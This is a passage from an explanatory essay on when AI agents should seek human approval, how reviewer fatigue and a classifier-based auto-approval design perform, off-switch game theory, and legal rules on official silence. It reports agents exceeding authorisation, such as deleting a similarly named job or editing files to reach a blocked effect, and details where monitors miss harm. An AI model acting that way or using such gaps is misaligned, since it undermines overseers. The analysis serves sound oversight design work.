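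Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity of C reviews. From then on, her chance of catching one at review number ℓ is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, her chance is 50% at the 50th review and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th. The safest policy now sends her fewer than all of the actions:

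| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she receives everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when only some actions are sent for approval. An extra request gives the reviewer a chance to stop a harmful action, but while she is tiring, it also lowers her chance of catching any later dangerous request by 0.02. If one harmful request is still to come that night, another request is worth sending only if its own chance of being harmful, multiplied by r, is above 0.02. The average server action has a 1% chance of being harmful, so it isn't worth sending.

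Turan simulated this fatigue rather than measuring it, and states that the peak follows from the choice of formula. The level of 64% to 72% also shouldn't guide settings, because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or a block. If 2 in 200 actions were harmful and the ranking worked reasonably well, the best share would be far lower. The model also overestimates the reviewer, since no group in the human studies caught everything, even at the start.

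Sending fewer requests may not be enough. In Yan's experiment, one group approved or refused every action, while another group of 35 people first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information). The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 and still covered every action that went too far. Yet the share of those actions that this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that judged every action.

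The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the task. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The result shows that people who receive fewer requests don't automatically review them better. It doesn't refute the idea of a peak, because eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone and the two groups' screens differed in several ways. A company that lets users write their own rules should also expect them to choose "ask" most of the time.

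### Ten requests or two hundred

Paid testers in Anthropic's study had a catch rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. We can use these rates to roughly estimate how many of the server agent's two harmful requests the engineer would catch. If she receives all 200 requests and both harmful ones come after the fiftieth, she catches an average of 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 harmful requests. If she receives only the ten riskiest requests, and these include 80% of the harmful ones, she catches an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.27.

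These inputs are illustrative. The catch rates come from testers in a mock environment, the 80% is an assumption about how well the company can rank actions, and the timing of the harmful requests favours the shorter list. Different inputs can reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Caught if she receives all 200 | Caught if she receives ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful requests come late, and the ten include 80% of harmful actions | 0.10 | 0.27 |
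| Harmful requests come at random times, with a 17% catch rate for the first 50 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| She doesn't tire and catches 17% all night | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Both come late, but the ten include only 20% of harmful actions | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The shorter list is better when the share of all harmful actions that it includes, multiplied by the engineer's catch rate when fresh, exceeds her average catch rate on the full queue. If both harmful requests come late in the queue, the list of ten must include at least 29% of the harmful actions. If they come at random times, it must include at least 47%. A company that doesn't know how good its ranking is can find out by carefully examining a random sample of the actions it didn't escalate.

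Even in the favourable case, 1.73 of the 2 harmful actions go ahead. A larger gain would have to come from how the engineer uses the time she saves. If three unhurried minutes per request raised her catch rate to 60%, she would stop 0.96 harmful actions a night. Harmful requests would also make up 16% of her list instead of 1%, and research on baggage screening suggests that people find targets more easily when targets are more common. Nobody has yet tested either effect on people who supervise agents at work.

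### Letting the agent earn autonomy

The list of actions that need approval can shrink as the agent proves reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes widening the agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, while some actions always need approval. Evidence from one class doesn't carry over to another, so three hundred carefully checked restarts without a harmful one are good evidence that restarts are safe, but not that the agent handles backups safely.

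The evidence has to concern what the agent proposed, before anyone corrected it. If an excellent engineer stops 1.6 of the 2 harmful actions each night, only 0.4 a night reach the servers, and the agent looks five times as safe as it is. If the company stops the reviews because of that record, the servers will again be exposed to 2 harmful actions a night. Azevedo calls this effect masking and argues that only performance before correction should count towards more autonomy. Azevedo's model also gives less weight to old records, since the agent and the servers change.

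An inattentive engineer distorts the record in a different way, because her log shows a long run of approved proposals. Turan suggests that a system could adjust its thresholds by learning which actions a reviewer always approves. If she approves everything, such a system would learn to act without her approval.

Software that predicts a user's decisions has the same weakness. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an agent could share in various scenarios, then built a model that predicted their answers with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. But many participants had granted more or less access than was appropriate, and a model that correctly predicts those answers repeats the mistake. The company should therefore use planted tests to check that the engineer actually reviews requests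 before approving them, and do so before it relaxes any requirement.

### Approval by classifier

The 190 actions that don't reach the engineer still need some check, and another AI model can provide one. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes over most of the approvals that the user would otherwise give. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design with three tiers:

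- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with narrow permissions that the user has granted. These actions run without a check. Broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, stop applying in auto mode because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without a check, because version control keeps earlier copies that the user can inspect and restore.
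- Tier 3 covers everything else, including operating-system commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier decides whether each of these may run.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word verdict. If it flags an action, the same model considers the action again, reasoning step by step. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. A person becomes involved only after repeated blocks.

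The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier. It also removes tool results, since an attacker could plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. The drawback is that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

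The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as mass deletion, switching off logs, or changing jobs that the agent didn't create. It also checks whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The classifier should block that, because the job could belong to someone else.

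Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones. Because the test included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

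At those rates, the full system would stop 1.7 of the server agent's 2 harmful actions a night and block about one harmless action. The fast filter alone would stop 1.9 but block 17 harmless ones. Anthropic chose the setting that interrupts less, which suits a programmer at a keyboard. A company whose agent works overnight may prefer the stricter filter, because a needless block often only means the agent has to try again.

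In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic defends the 17% by comparing auto mode with what it replaces. It says auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It doesn't offer auto mode as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The engineer's most important requests fall under that recommendation.

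Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, equivalent to damaging a live system, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the classifier may account for only part of the difference.

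### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Auto mode does much worse when the user's instruction is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for DevOps work, the job of deploying and running software. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. They judged each of the agent's 253 actions that changed something.

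| | Anthropic's test | Test by Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | Prompts written to be ambiguous |
| Size | 52 overeager and 10,000 ordinary actions | 253 actions from 128 prompts |
| Harmful actions missed | 17% | 81.0% overall, 70.3% of those the classifier saw |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 31.9% of those the classifier saw |

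Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's because the workloads are so different. Their test identifies where auto mode fails, but it doesn't measure how often users give such instructions. Anthropic's 52 cases are also limited because they include only actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the April 2026 test. For example, the classifier now receives information about whether a project contains unsaved work before classifying a command that could discard it.

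The ambiguous prompts may be the closer match for the server agent, because "Free up some disk space" doesn't specify which files the agent may delete. If the classifier checked every action and performed as it did on those prompts, it would on average stop 0.6 of the 2 harmful actions a night and block 63 harmless ones.

Part of the problem is that auto mode's tiers let edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions in the test by Ji and colleagues. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the harmful actions in that group of tasks. Version control can restore a settings file, but it can't undo what a live server did after reading the changed version. A company that uses auto mode for server maintenance should therefore have the classifier or a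 person check edits to live settings.

Other harm can't be seen by reading the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to update a database with a standard command that also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Their own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy, shows another AI model what changed, and keeps the result only if that model approves. The model blocked this command after Caper reported that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

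Auto mode's classifier and Caper were both tested inside Claude Code, with everything else kept the same. Of 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, 14.8% ended in harm with the classifier and 10.0% with Caper. Of 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, 62.7% ended in harm with the classifier and 6.9% with Caper. An agent with no approval step, running in different software, caused harm in 19.7% of the first set of tasks and 71.6% of the second.

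Both the agent and the classifier used models from other companies, so the test is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product that Anthropic sells. The researchers also built Caper and the second set of tasks themselves. Still, the gap probably arose because the classifier could not see what the tool would do. Rehearsing an action on a copy would help the engineer by showing what the action would do, though it can miss harm that appears only later or outside the copy.

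Having a person review the commands a classifier allows may add less protection than their separate catch rates suggest, because both can miss the same things. In Anthropic's study, testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. The engineer's ten requests are probably better used for questions about what the user meant, which the classifier is known to judge poorly. If she told the agent to clear out old backups, she can say in seconds whether that includes the archive server. If a colleague gave the instruction, the question should go to the colleague.

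## Deciding what silence means: proceed or stop

Suppose the company sends the engineer ten requests a night, and she has answered six by the deadline. The default rule decides the other four. Always stopping the agent can itself cause harm, for example if a database crashes because nobody was awake to approve a restart. If the agent always proceeds, an unanswered request does little more than notify the engineer. The better default depends on how much good or harm the action is likely to do, and a simple model from AI safety research shows how.

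### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which is negative if the action would harm her. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value is.

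The robot moves first. It can act at once, ask and wait, or switch itself off. If it asks, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human allows the action | Payoff if the human switches the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U (the human has no say) |
| Ask and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let m be the mean of U. Without asking, the robot does best to act if m is positive and switch itself off if m is negative, so it can expect the larger of m and 0. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so asking is worth:

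G = E[max(U, 0)]

Here E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. G is never less than the larger of m and 0, and it is strictly greater if the action could turn out either good or bad. For example, if U is equally likely to be +10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 5, because the human blocks the action when U is −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

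The robot gains from asking the human only if it is unsure of U, the value of the action, and her answer depends on U. If the robot is certain that U is +10, it has nothing to learn by asking, and it may lose value if she might make a mistake. If she answers by tossing a coin, asking is worth m/2, where m is the expected value of U. That is worse than acting at once when m is positive, and worse than switching off when m is negative. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

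Most people are somewhere between a perfect judge and a coin. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain from asking, compared with the robot's best alternative, is:

gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |m| × Pr(C)

In this formula, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The slope of π, written π′, measures how much more readily she allows better actions. If she approves everything unread or never answers, the slope is zero and the robot gains nothing by asking.

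Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any beliefs and any error rates. Let L be the average harm, E[max(−U, 0)], so that m = G − L. If the human allows helpful actions with probability a and harmful ones with probability b, their result comes down to:

value of asking = aG − bL

Earlier work on the off-switch problem represents a fallible human as someone who sometimes chooses the worse option on purpose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial and instead model a person who confuses options of similar value. They reach much the same conclusion, that a robot facing a fallible human has a reason to ask the human only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. In 1,000 simulated decisions, a robot that relied on a single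 best estimate of those preferences never asked.

The argument can fail even when the human is attentive. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) points out that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that asking would reveal what people prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the incentive disappears in an agent that treats its goal as settled, and Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that it can fail in an agent whose model of human preferences is wrong. For now, we assume that the server agent shares the company's aims, estimates m correctly and reports it honestly.

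### An overseer who may not answer

In the off-switch game, the human always answers. Suppose instead that the engineer reviews a request and decides it correctly with probability p, approves it without review with probability q, and stays silent with probability s = 1 − p − q. Suppose also that these probabilities don't depend on U. The calculations that follow illustrate this variation on the game and are not a published result.

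When she reviews a request, the company gets G on average, because only good actions go ahead. A blind approval yields m, the value of an average action. Silence yields 0 if the agent stops and m if it proceeds. The value of asking is therefore:

- If silence means stop: pG + qm
- If silence means proceed: pG + qm + sm

The two differ by sm. If m is positive, the agent should proceed when nobody answers, and if m is negative, it should stop. The company can choose between these defaults without knowing how attentive the engineer is, although it does need to know whether asking her is worthwhile.

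The term qm appears in both formulas, because a blind approval counts as an answer, so neither default protects the company from it.

The formula from Wängberg and colleagues gives the same result. Under "stop", harmful actions go ahead only when the engineer approves them blindly, so b = q. Under "proceed", they also go ahead when she is silent, so b = q + s. If she sometimes misses harm in the requests she reviews, both values fall by the same amount and the better default stays the same.

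### Two worked cases

In the first example, the action is probably good. U has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the action has a 16% chance of doing harm, and G is about 1.083. The engineer never approves blindly (q = 0), so she either reviews the request or stays silent.

| Review rate (p) | Ask, silence means stop | Ask, silence means proceed | Act without asking |
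|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1 |

Under "stop", the agent does better by not asking unless p is above about 0.92. A default meant to keep the agent under control therefore gives even a well-meaning agent a reason to avoid asking. Asking prevents an average harm of pL but loses an average of sm when requests to take good actions aren't answered in time. Here L is only 0.083, so even occasional silence outweighs the benefit of frequent review. Review is more useful when there is more uncertainty, so the threshold falls to about 0.72 if the standard deviation is 2.

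If silence means "proceed", asking is never worse than acting at once, as long as asking takes no time or effort. The company can also forbid the agent to act without asking, but if silence means "stop", the company loses the value of every good action whose request goes unanswered.

The second case is an action that nearly always helps a little but occasionally does great damage. It has a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −200, so m is −1.01. G is 0.99, since a perfect reviewer would allow the action 99% of the time. The engineer reviews 30% of requests, approves 50% blindly and leaves 20% unanswered:

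- Stop: 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.5 × (−1.01) = −0.21
- Proceed: −0.21 + 0.2 × (−1.01) = −0.41

"Stop" is better because m is negative, but it still loses value. The company would do better to forbid the action, since forbidding it is worth 0. Asking is worthwhile under "stop" only if pG exceeds q|m|, which here means that the engineer must review slightly more requests than she approves blindly.

If the same engineer slept through the requests she now approves blindly, q would be 0, s would be 0.7, and asking under "stop" would be worth +0.30. A sleeping overseer is therefore safer than one who approves blindly, if silence stops the agent. Under "proceed", asking is worth −0.41 with either overseer, because every unreviewed action goes ahead.

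### A default for each kind of action

Since the default depends on m, the company can set a separate default for each kind of action. To do this, the company has to measure U against what will happen if the agent does nothing. The off-switch game sets the value of that outcome to zero, but doing nothing can be expensive. Suppose the database from the earlier example will crash at a cost of $2,000 unless the agent restarts it, and the restart has a 5% chance of ruining a backup worth $5,000. Compared with doing nothing, the restart is worth +$2,000 if it goes well and −$3,000 if it doesn't, for an average of +$1,750.

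If an action brings a benefit B when harmless and a net loss C when harmful, and h is the probability of harm, then m is positive when:

h < B / (B + C)

The table uses the earlier harm estimates for restarting a program and deleting backups, and invented figures for the rest.

| Action | Benefit if harmless | Chance of harm | Net loss if harmful | Average value | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
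| Restart a crashed program | $30 | 1% | $50 | +$29 | Proceed |
| Restart the database before its disk fills | $2,000 | 5% | $3,000 | +$1,750 | Proceed |
| Install a routine update | $25 | 1% | $3,000 | −$5 | Stop, narrowly |
| Delete backups permanently | $40 | 2% | $100,000 | −$1,961 | Stop |

Choosing the wrong default costs s × |m| per request. For the update, with a 20% chance of silence, that is about a dollar, so the company shouldn't spend long on the choice unless it couldn't absorb an occasional $3,000 loss. For the backups, the wrong default costs about $392 per request.

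The chance of harm is hard to estimate when harm is rare and severe. In the second worked case, "proceed" is right only if h is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. To be 95% confident of that, the company needs about 600 carefully checked actions in a row with no harm. Without such a record, it should treat silence as "stop".

The company must also estimate h for the actions that reach the engineer. If her list of ten includes 80% of the harmful actions, h is 16% rather than 1%. "Proceed" is then right only if the harm would be less than about five times the benefit. The better the company is at choosing which actions to escalate, the more often it should treat silence as "stop".

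Existing designs handle silence differently. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide agent systems, lets each organisation choose whether to end or hold an action when an approval request times out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user again, proceeding with a safe default, or aborting. For recoverable actions such as modifying a file, it has the agent go ahead and tell the user, who can undo the change.

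*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses it tested (software that connects a model to its tools) wait for an answer without a time limit. It explains that refusing after a timeout answers on the person's behalf, while an unlimited wait avoids this but can stall the agent's work. An unlimited wait still has a default outcome, though, because the agent does nothing until someone responds. If it asked to restart the database to keep the disk from filling, the disk will fill while it waits.

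### The cost of asking and the value of waiting

So far we have assumed that asking costs nothing. If it costs k in the engineer's time and attention, then when silence means "proceed", asking is worthwhile only if pL exceeds k. Restarting a crashed program, for example, does an average of $0.50 in harm. An engineer who reviews half of her requests prevents $0.25 of that, but a three-minute review costs $3 if her time is worth $60 an hour, so the agent should restart the program without asking.

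For deleting backups, the realistic alternative to asking is leaving the backups alone. If the engineer reviews half of these requests and never approves blindly, asking gains $19.60 on average, minus $3 for her time. But if she blindly approves one request in a hundred, the expected loss is $19.61, which is more than the gain. Deleting backups with an approval step is worthwhile only if the engineer is almost perfectly reliable, so the company should buy more storage or find a reversible way to free some.

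Benavoli and colleagues add a cost of communication to their version of the game and find that a robot with no uncertainty then never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for asking, but in practice the cost is hard to avoid.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, argue that a robot that takes into account the burden of asking a human will sometimes act without asking. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) They describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would demand so much attention that it would be practically useless. Freedman and Gleave doubt that such perfect deference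 is desirable. *When not to help* (2025) studied a related problem by simulating an assistant that timed its advice to the user's changing level of engagement. This assistant outperformed both one that advised constantly and one that never advised.

Delay can itself cause harm. Suppose the agent asks about the database at 2:40 and the disk will be full at 3:10. Waiting until 3:00 does little harm and gives the engineer 20 minutes to wake up, but an approval at 3:20 comes too late. The agent should therefore apply the default shortly before the action starts to lose its value. An old approval may also no longer fit the situation. *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, records a person's approval and then checks the action again under current conditions before the action can start.

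"Stop" can mean dropping an action or holding it until somebody answers. Holding is often better because the company can still act in the morning, whereas an irreversible action tonight removes the choice. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wild land. When more information is coming, keeping the option open has value in itself, and an irreversible decision destroys that value.

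In the second worked case, suppose a rested engineer reviews 90% of requests in the morning and blindly approves the other 10%. Holding the request until morning is worth 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 1.01 = 0.79, minus any loss from the delay. Unless that loss exceeds 0.79, holding the request is better than dropping the action or applying either default overnight.

Holding can also be better than proceeding when m is positive. In the first case, a review that is certain to happen in the morning and makes no mistakes is worth 1.083, compared with 1 for proceeding tonight, so the agent should hold if the loss from delay is less than 0.083. The sign of m decides the choice only when the agent must act now or never. When the agent can hold the request, it should proceed only if m is greater than the value of waiting.

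If the agent can take a reversible version of the action, the default when nobody answers may change. Suppose that moving files to a holding folder cuts the loss in the second case from 200 to 2. The average value rises from −1.01 to +0.97, so the agent can move the files without an answer and leave permanent deletion for the morning.

Freedman and Gleave find a similar need to separate "not this action" from "shut down". In their 100-round game, action A is worth −1 and action B is worth +1. The robot proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. A robot that maximises the human's payoff would stay on, because it could propose something better in the remaining 99 rounds. Adding a third answer, "wait", lets the human object only to A, so the robot no longer has a reason to ignore a shutdown order. The server agent needs the same distinction, so that silence about one deletion puts that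 deletion on hold without stopping maintenance on every server.

### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. On the servers, the agent might know that a backup program has a file open, while the engineer knows that the finance team keeps invoices in the log folder. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. They keep the other favourable assumptions: both sides want the same outcome, asking carries no penalty, the human is rational and the game lasts one round.

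In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Another program has written the deletion code, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. Only the agent knows which kind of code it is. The payoffs for running it are:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
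|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to allow it on version 2.0, where the average is +2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. The agent does better if it asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, because legacy code at worst fails harmlessly. The user's best policy stays the same, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4. So an agent should sometimes act without the user's approval, even when its goals match hers exactly and she is perfectly rational and available to ask.

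The same payoffs determine what the agent should do if she doesn't answer. Legacy code has an average value of +1, so the agent can go ahead. Modern code has an average value of 0, so the default makes no difference on average, though a company that wants to avoid crashes would choose "stop". The default should depend on the average value given what the agent has seen, and a single default for "deleting files" would ignore that information. The company therefore also depends on the agent to use its private information honestly.

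Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always ask without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to ask if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make it best for the agent to ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the best policy is to ask less often, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge helps her judge one type of code so well that the agent does better by asking only about that type.

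A user can learn something from the fact that an agent asks. If the agent asks only about modern code, the user can infer from a request that the code is modern. Likewise, an engineer who knows that the agent asks only when it detects a possible problem should treat each request as a sign of one. Garber and colleagues find that when the human doesn't make such inferences, giving them more information can make the outcome worse.

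One remedy is for the agent to include what it knows in the request. If it can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without loss. But if it can choose from only a limited set of messages, adding one more to the set can make an agent that always asked almost never ask. The researchers constructed these examples and leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Still, the examples suggest that the company shouldn't treat a high number of requests as evidence of safety.

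*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model in another direction, to many rounds in which the human also chooses whether to oversee.

### What the agent can infer from silence

In some arrangements, the agent announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone objects. As with monitoring, silence can come from a satisfied engineer or an absent one, so it is only limited evidence that the action is safe.

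Suppose that 5% of the announced actions are harmful, the engineer reviews 30% of them, and she objects to 90% of the harmful ones she reviews. She never objects to harmless ones. Out of 1,000 announcements, 50 are harmful. She reviews 15 of those and objects to 13.5 on average, which leaves 36.5 harmful actions among the 986.5 that drew no objection. Silence has lowered the probability of harm from 5% to 3.7%. In general, if h is the probability of harm beforehand and d is the share of reviewed harms to which she objects:

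probability of harm after silence = h(1 − pd) / (1 − hpd)

| Review rate (p) | Probability of harm after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 30% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

At a 30% review rate, silence will rarely change what the agent should do. It changes the right choice from stopping to proceeding only if the harm would be between 19 and 26 times as large as the benefit. Below that range the agent should proceed anyway, and above it the agent should still stop.

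The company can learn more by recording whether she opened the announcement. If opening it means she reviewed it, her silence afterward lowers the probability of harm to 0.5%. If she never opened it, the probability stays at 5%. The agent should treat these cases differently, even though the log contains no objection in either.

An agent can easily read too much into repeated silence. Suppose it has announced the same clean-up on ten nights and nobody has objected. If the engineer had an independent 30% chance of reviewing the clean-up each night, the probability that it is harmful would now be only about 0.2%. If instead there is a 30% chance that she reads the announcements every night and a 70% chance that she never reads them, the probability is still about 3.6%, hardly lower than after one silent night. An agent that treats each silent night as independent evidence will become confident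 because its overseer is consistently absent.

Silence can even be evidence that a request is harmful. Suppose sign-off is required, and the engineer answers requests that look routine but sets aside the puzzling ones. If she answers 90% of the harmless requests and only 60% of the harmful ones, an unanswered request has a 17% chance of being harmful, compared with 5% for all requests. The earlier formulas assumed that silence didn't depend on U. Where it does, the company should set the default by the average value of *unanswered* requests, which it can estimate by having someone examine a sample later.

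### Learning from missing feedback and predicted approval

The problem of interpreting silence predates today's AI agents. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Robert Loftin and colleagues noted that people who train a learning program with rewards and punishments often give neither, and that the meaning of their silence depends on the trainer. Someone who mostly punishes mistakes stays silent when the program is right, while someone who mostly rewards success stays silent when it is wrong.

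Their method therefore estimates each trainer's habits as well as the behaviour the trainer wants. Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a trainer stays silent after 80% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. If the trainer is silent, there is an 80% chance that the action was right. If the trainer has the opposite habits, the chance is 20%. In user studies, people used different strategies, and programs that interpreted feedback this way learned faster than programs that treated it as a numerical score.

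The method relies on trainers who are watching. A trainer who has left the room gives no feedback after either right or wrong actions, so her silence doesn't indicate whether an action was right. The company would have to find out how often the engineer reviews requests, for instance with planted tests, before letting the server agent learn from the ones she leaves unanswered.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different approach in his 2014 essay *Approval-directed agents*. Most agents in theoretical work choose whichever action best achieves a goal. An approval-directed agent chooses the action it predicts its overseer would rate most highly if she considered it at length. The agent acts on its prediction, so she doesn't have to answer every time. Christiano hoped such an agent would also be safer when its designers made mistakes, because it would have no separate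 goal to pursue against the overseer's wishes.

The idea of predicting human judgements soon became practical. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, trained a model to predict their choices, and trained the agent on the model's predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Developers later used this technique, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is closer to the original proposal. It rewards each step according to how promising an overseer judges it to be, rather than by its later results, which gives the agent less reason to set up tricks over several steps.

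When the engineer doesn't answer, predicting what she would approve could help the server agent, because it is a better guide than a fixed default. But a prediction can't supply facts that only she knows, such as where the invoices are. Christiano's proposal also depends on her considered opinion, and a model trained on approvals given without reading the requests would predict more approvals of that kind.

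## Deadlines after which official silence counts as a decision

Public authorities often fail to answer applications, so legislatures have been choosing default rules for more than a century. Under *positive silence*, an application counts as granted if the authority hasn't answered by a deadline, and under *negative silence* it counts as refused. The applicant is like the server agent, which proposes an action, and the official is like the overseer.

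### Which applications silence grants

Under Article 13(4) of the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC on services in the internal market* (2006), a permit for a service business generally counts as granted if the authority does not respond by the deadline, a rule known as positive silence. A member state can make different arrangements only for "overriding reasons relating to the public interest", which include the legitimate interests of third parties.

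The rest of Article 13 limits when silence can count as approval. The authority must fix the period and publish it in advance, and the period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. If the case is complex, the authority can extend the period once for a limited time, but it must give its reasons before the original period ends. It must also acknowledge each application, state the deadline and the means of redress, and warn, where applicable, that silence will count as approval.

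Britain copied this rule into *The Provision of Services Regulations 2009*, which grants authorisation by default "unless different arrangements are in place". The regulation repeats the public-interest test without listing exceptions, so applicants have to look for them in each authority's guidance. Knowsley Council's *Tacit consent* excludes applications that could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. Someone who wants to open a pet shop, for example, must contact the council about a delay rather than assume it has agreed.

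Outside this scheme, official silence in Britain more often counts as refusal than as approval, according to the British answers to ACA-Europe's questionnaire for judges, *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023). If a local authority doesn't decide a planning application in time, the law treats it as refused so that the applicant can appeal. For some licences, silence instead keeps the existing licence in force. If the owner of a sex shop applies to renew its licence before it expires, the licence continues until the authority decides or the owner withdraws the application.

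Spain has made positive silence the general rule for applications. According to the Spanish answers to ACA-Europe, Law 39/2015 gives an authority three months to decide if no other rule sets a period. Silence after the deadline counts as approval unless a statute, EU law or international law provides otherwise. The law treats silence as refusal for activities that may damage the environment, claims for compensation from the state, requests that would transfer public property or public services, and challenges to earlier decisions. Most social security claims also fail if nobody answers.

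| Application | If the authority doesn't answer |
|---|---|
| Permit for a service business in the EU | Usually granted |
| Building licence in Spain | Usually granted |
| Activity in Spain that may damage the environment | Refused |
| Most social security claims in Spain | Refused |
| Planning permission in England | Refused, so that the applicant can appeal |
| Renewal of a sex shop's licence in Britain | The old licence continues |

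These choices roughly fit the rule that the agent should proceed when an action's average value is positive. Most people who apply to open an ordinary business would get a permit anyway, and a delay costs them income, whereas pollution can do irreversible harm.

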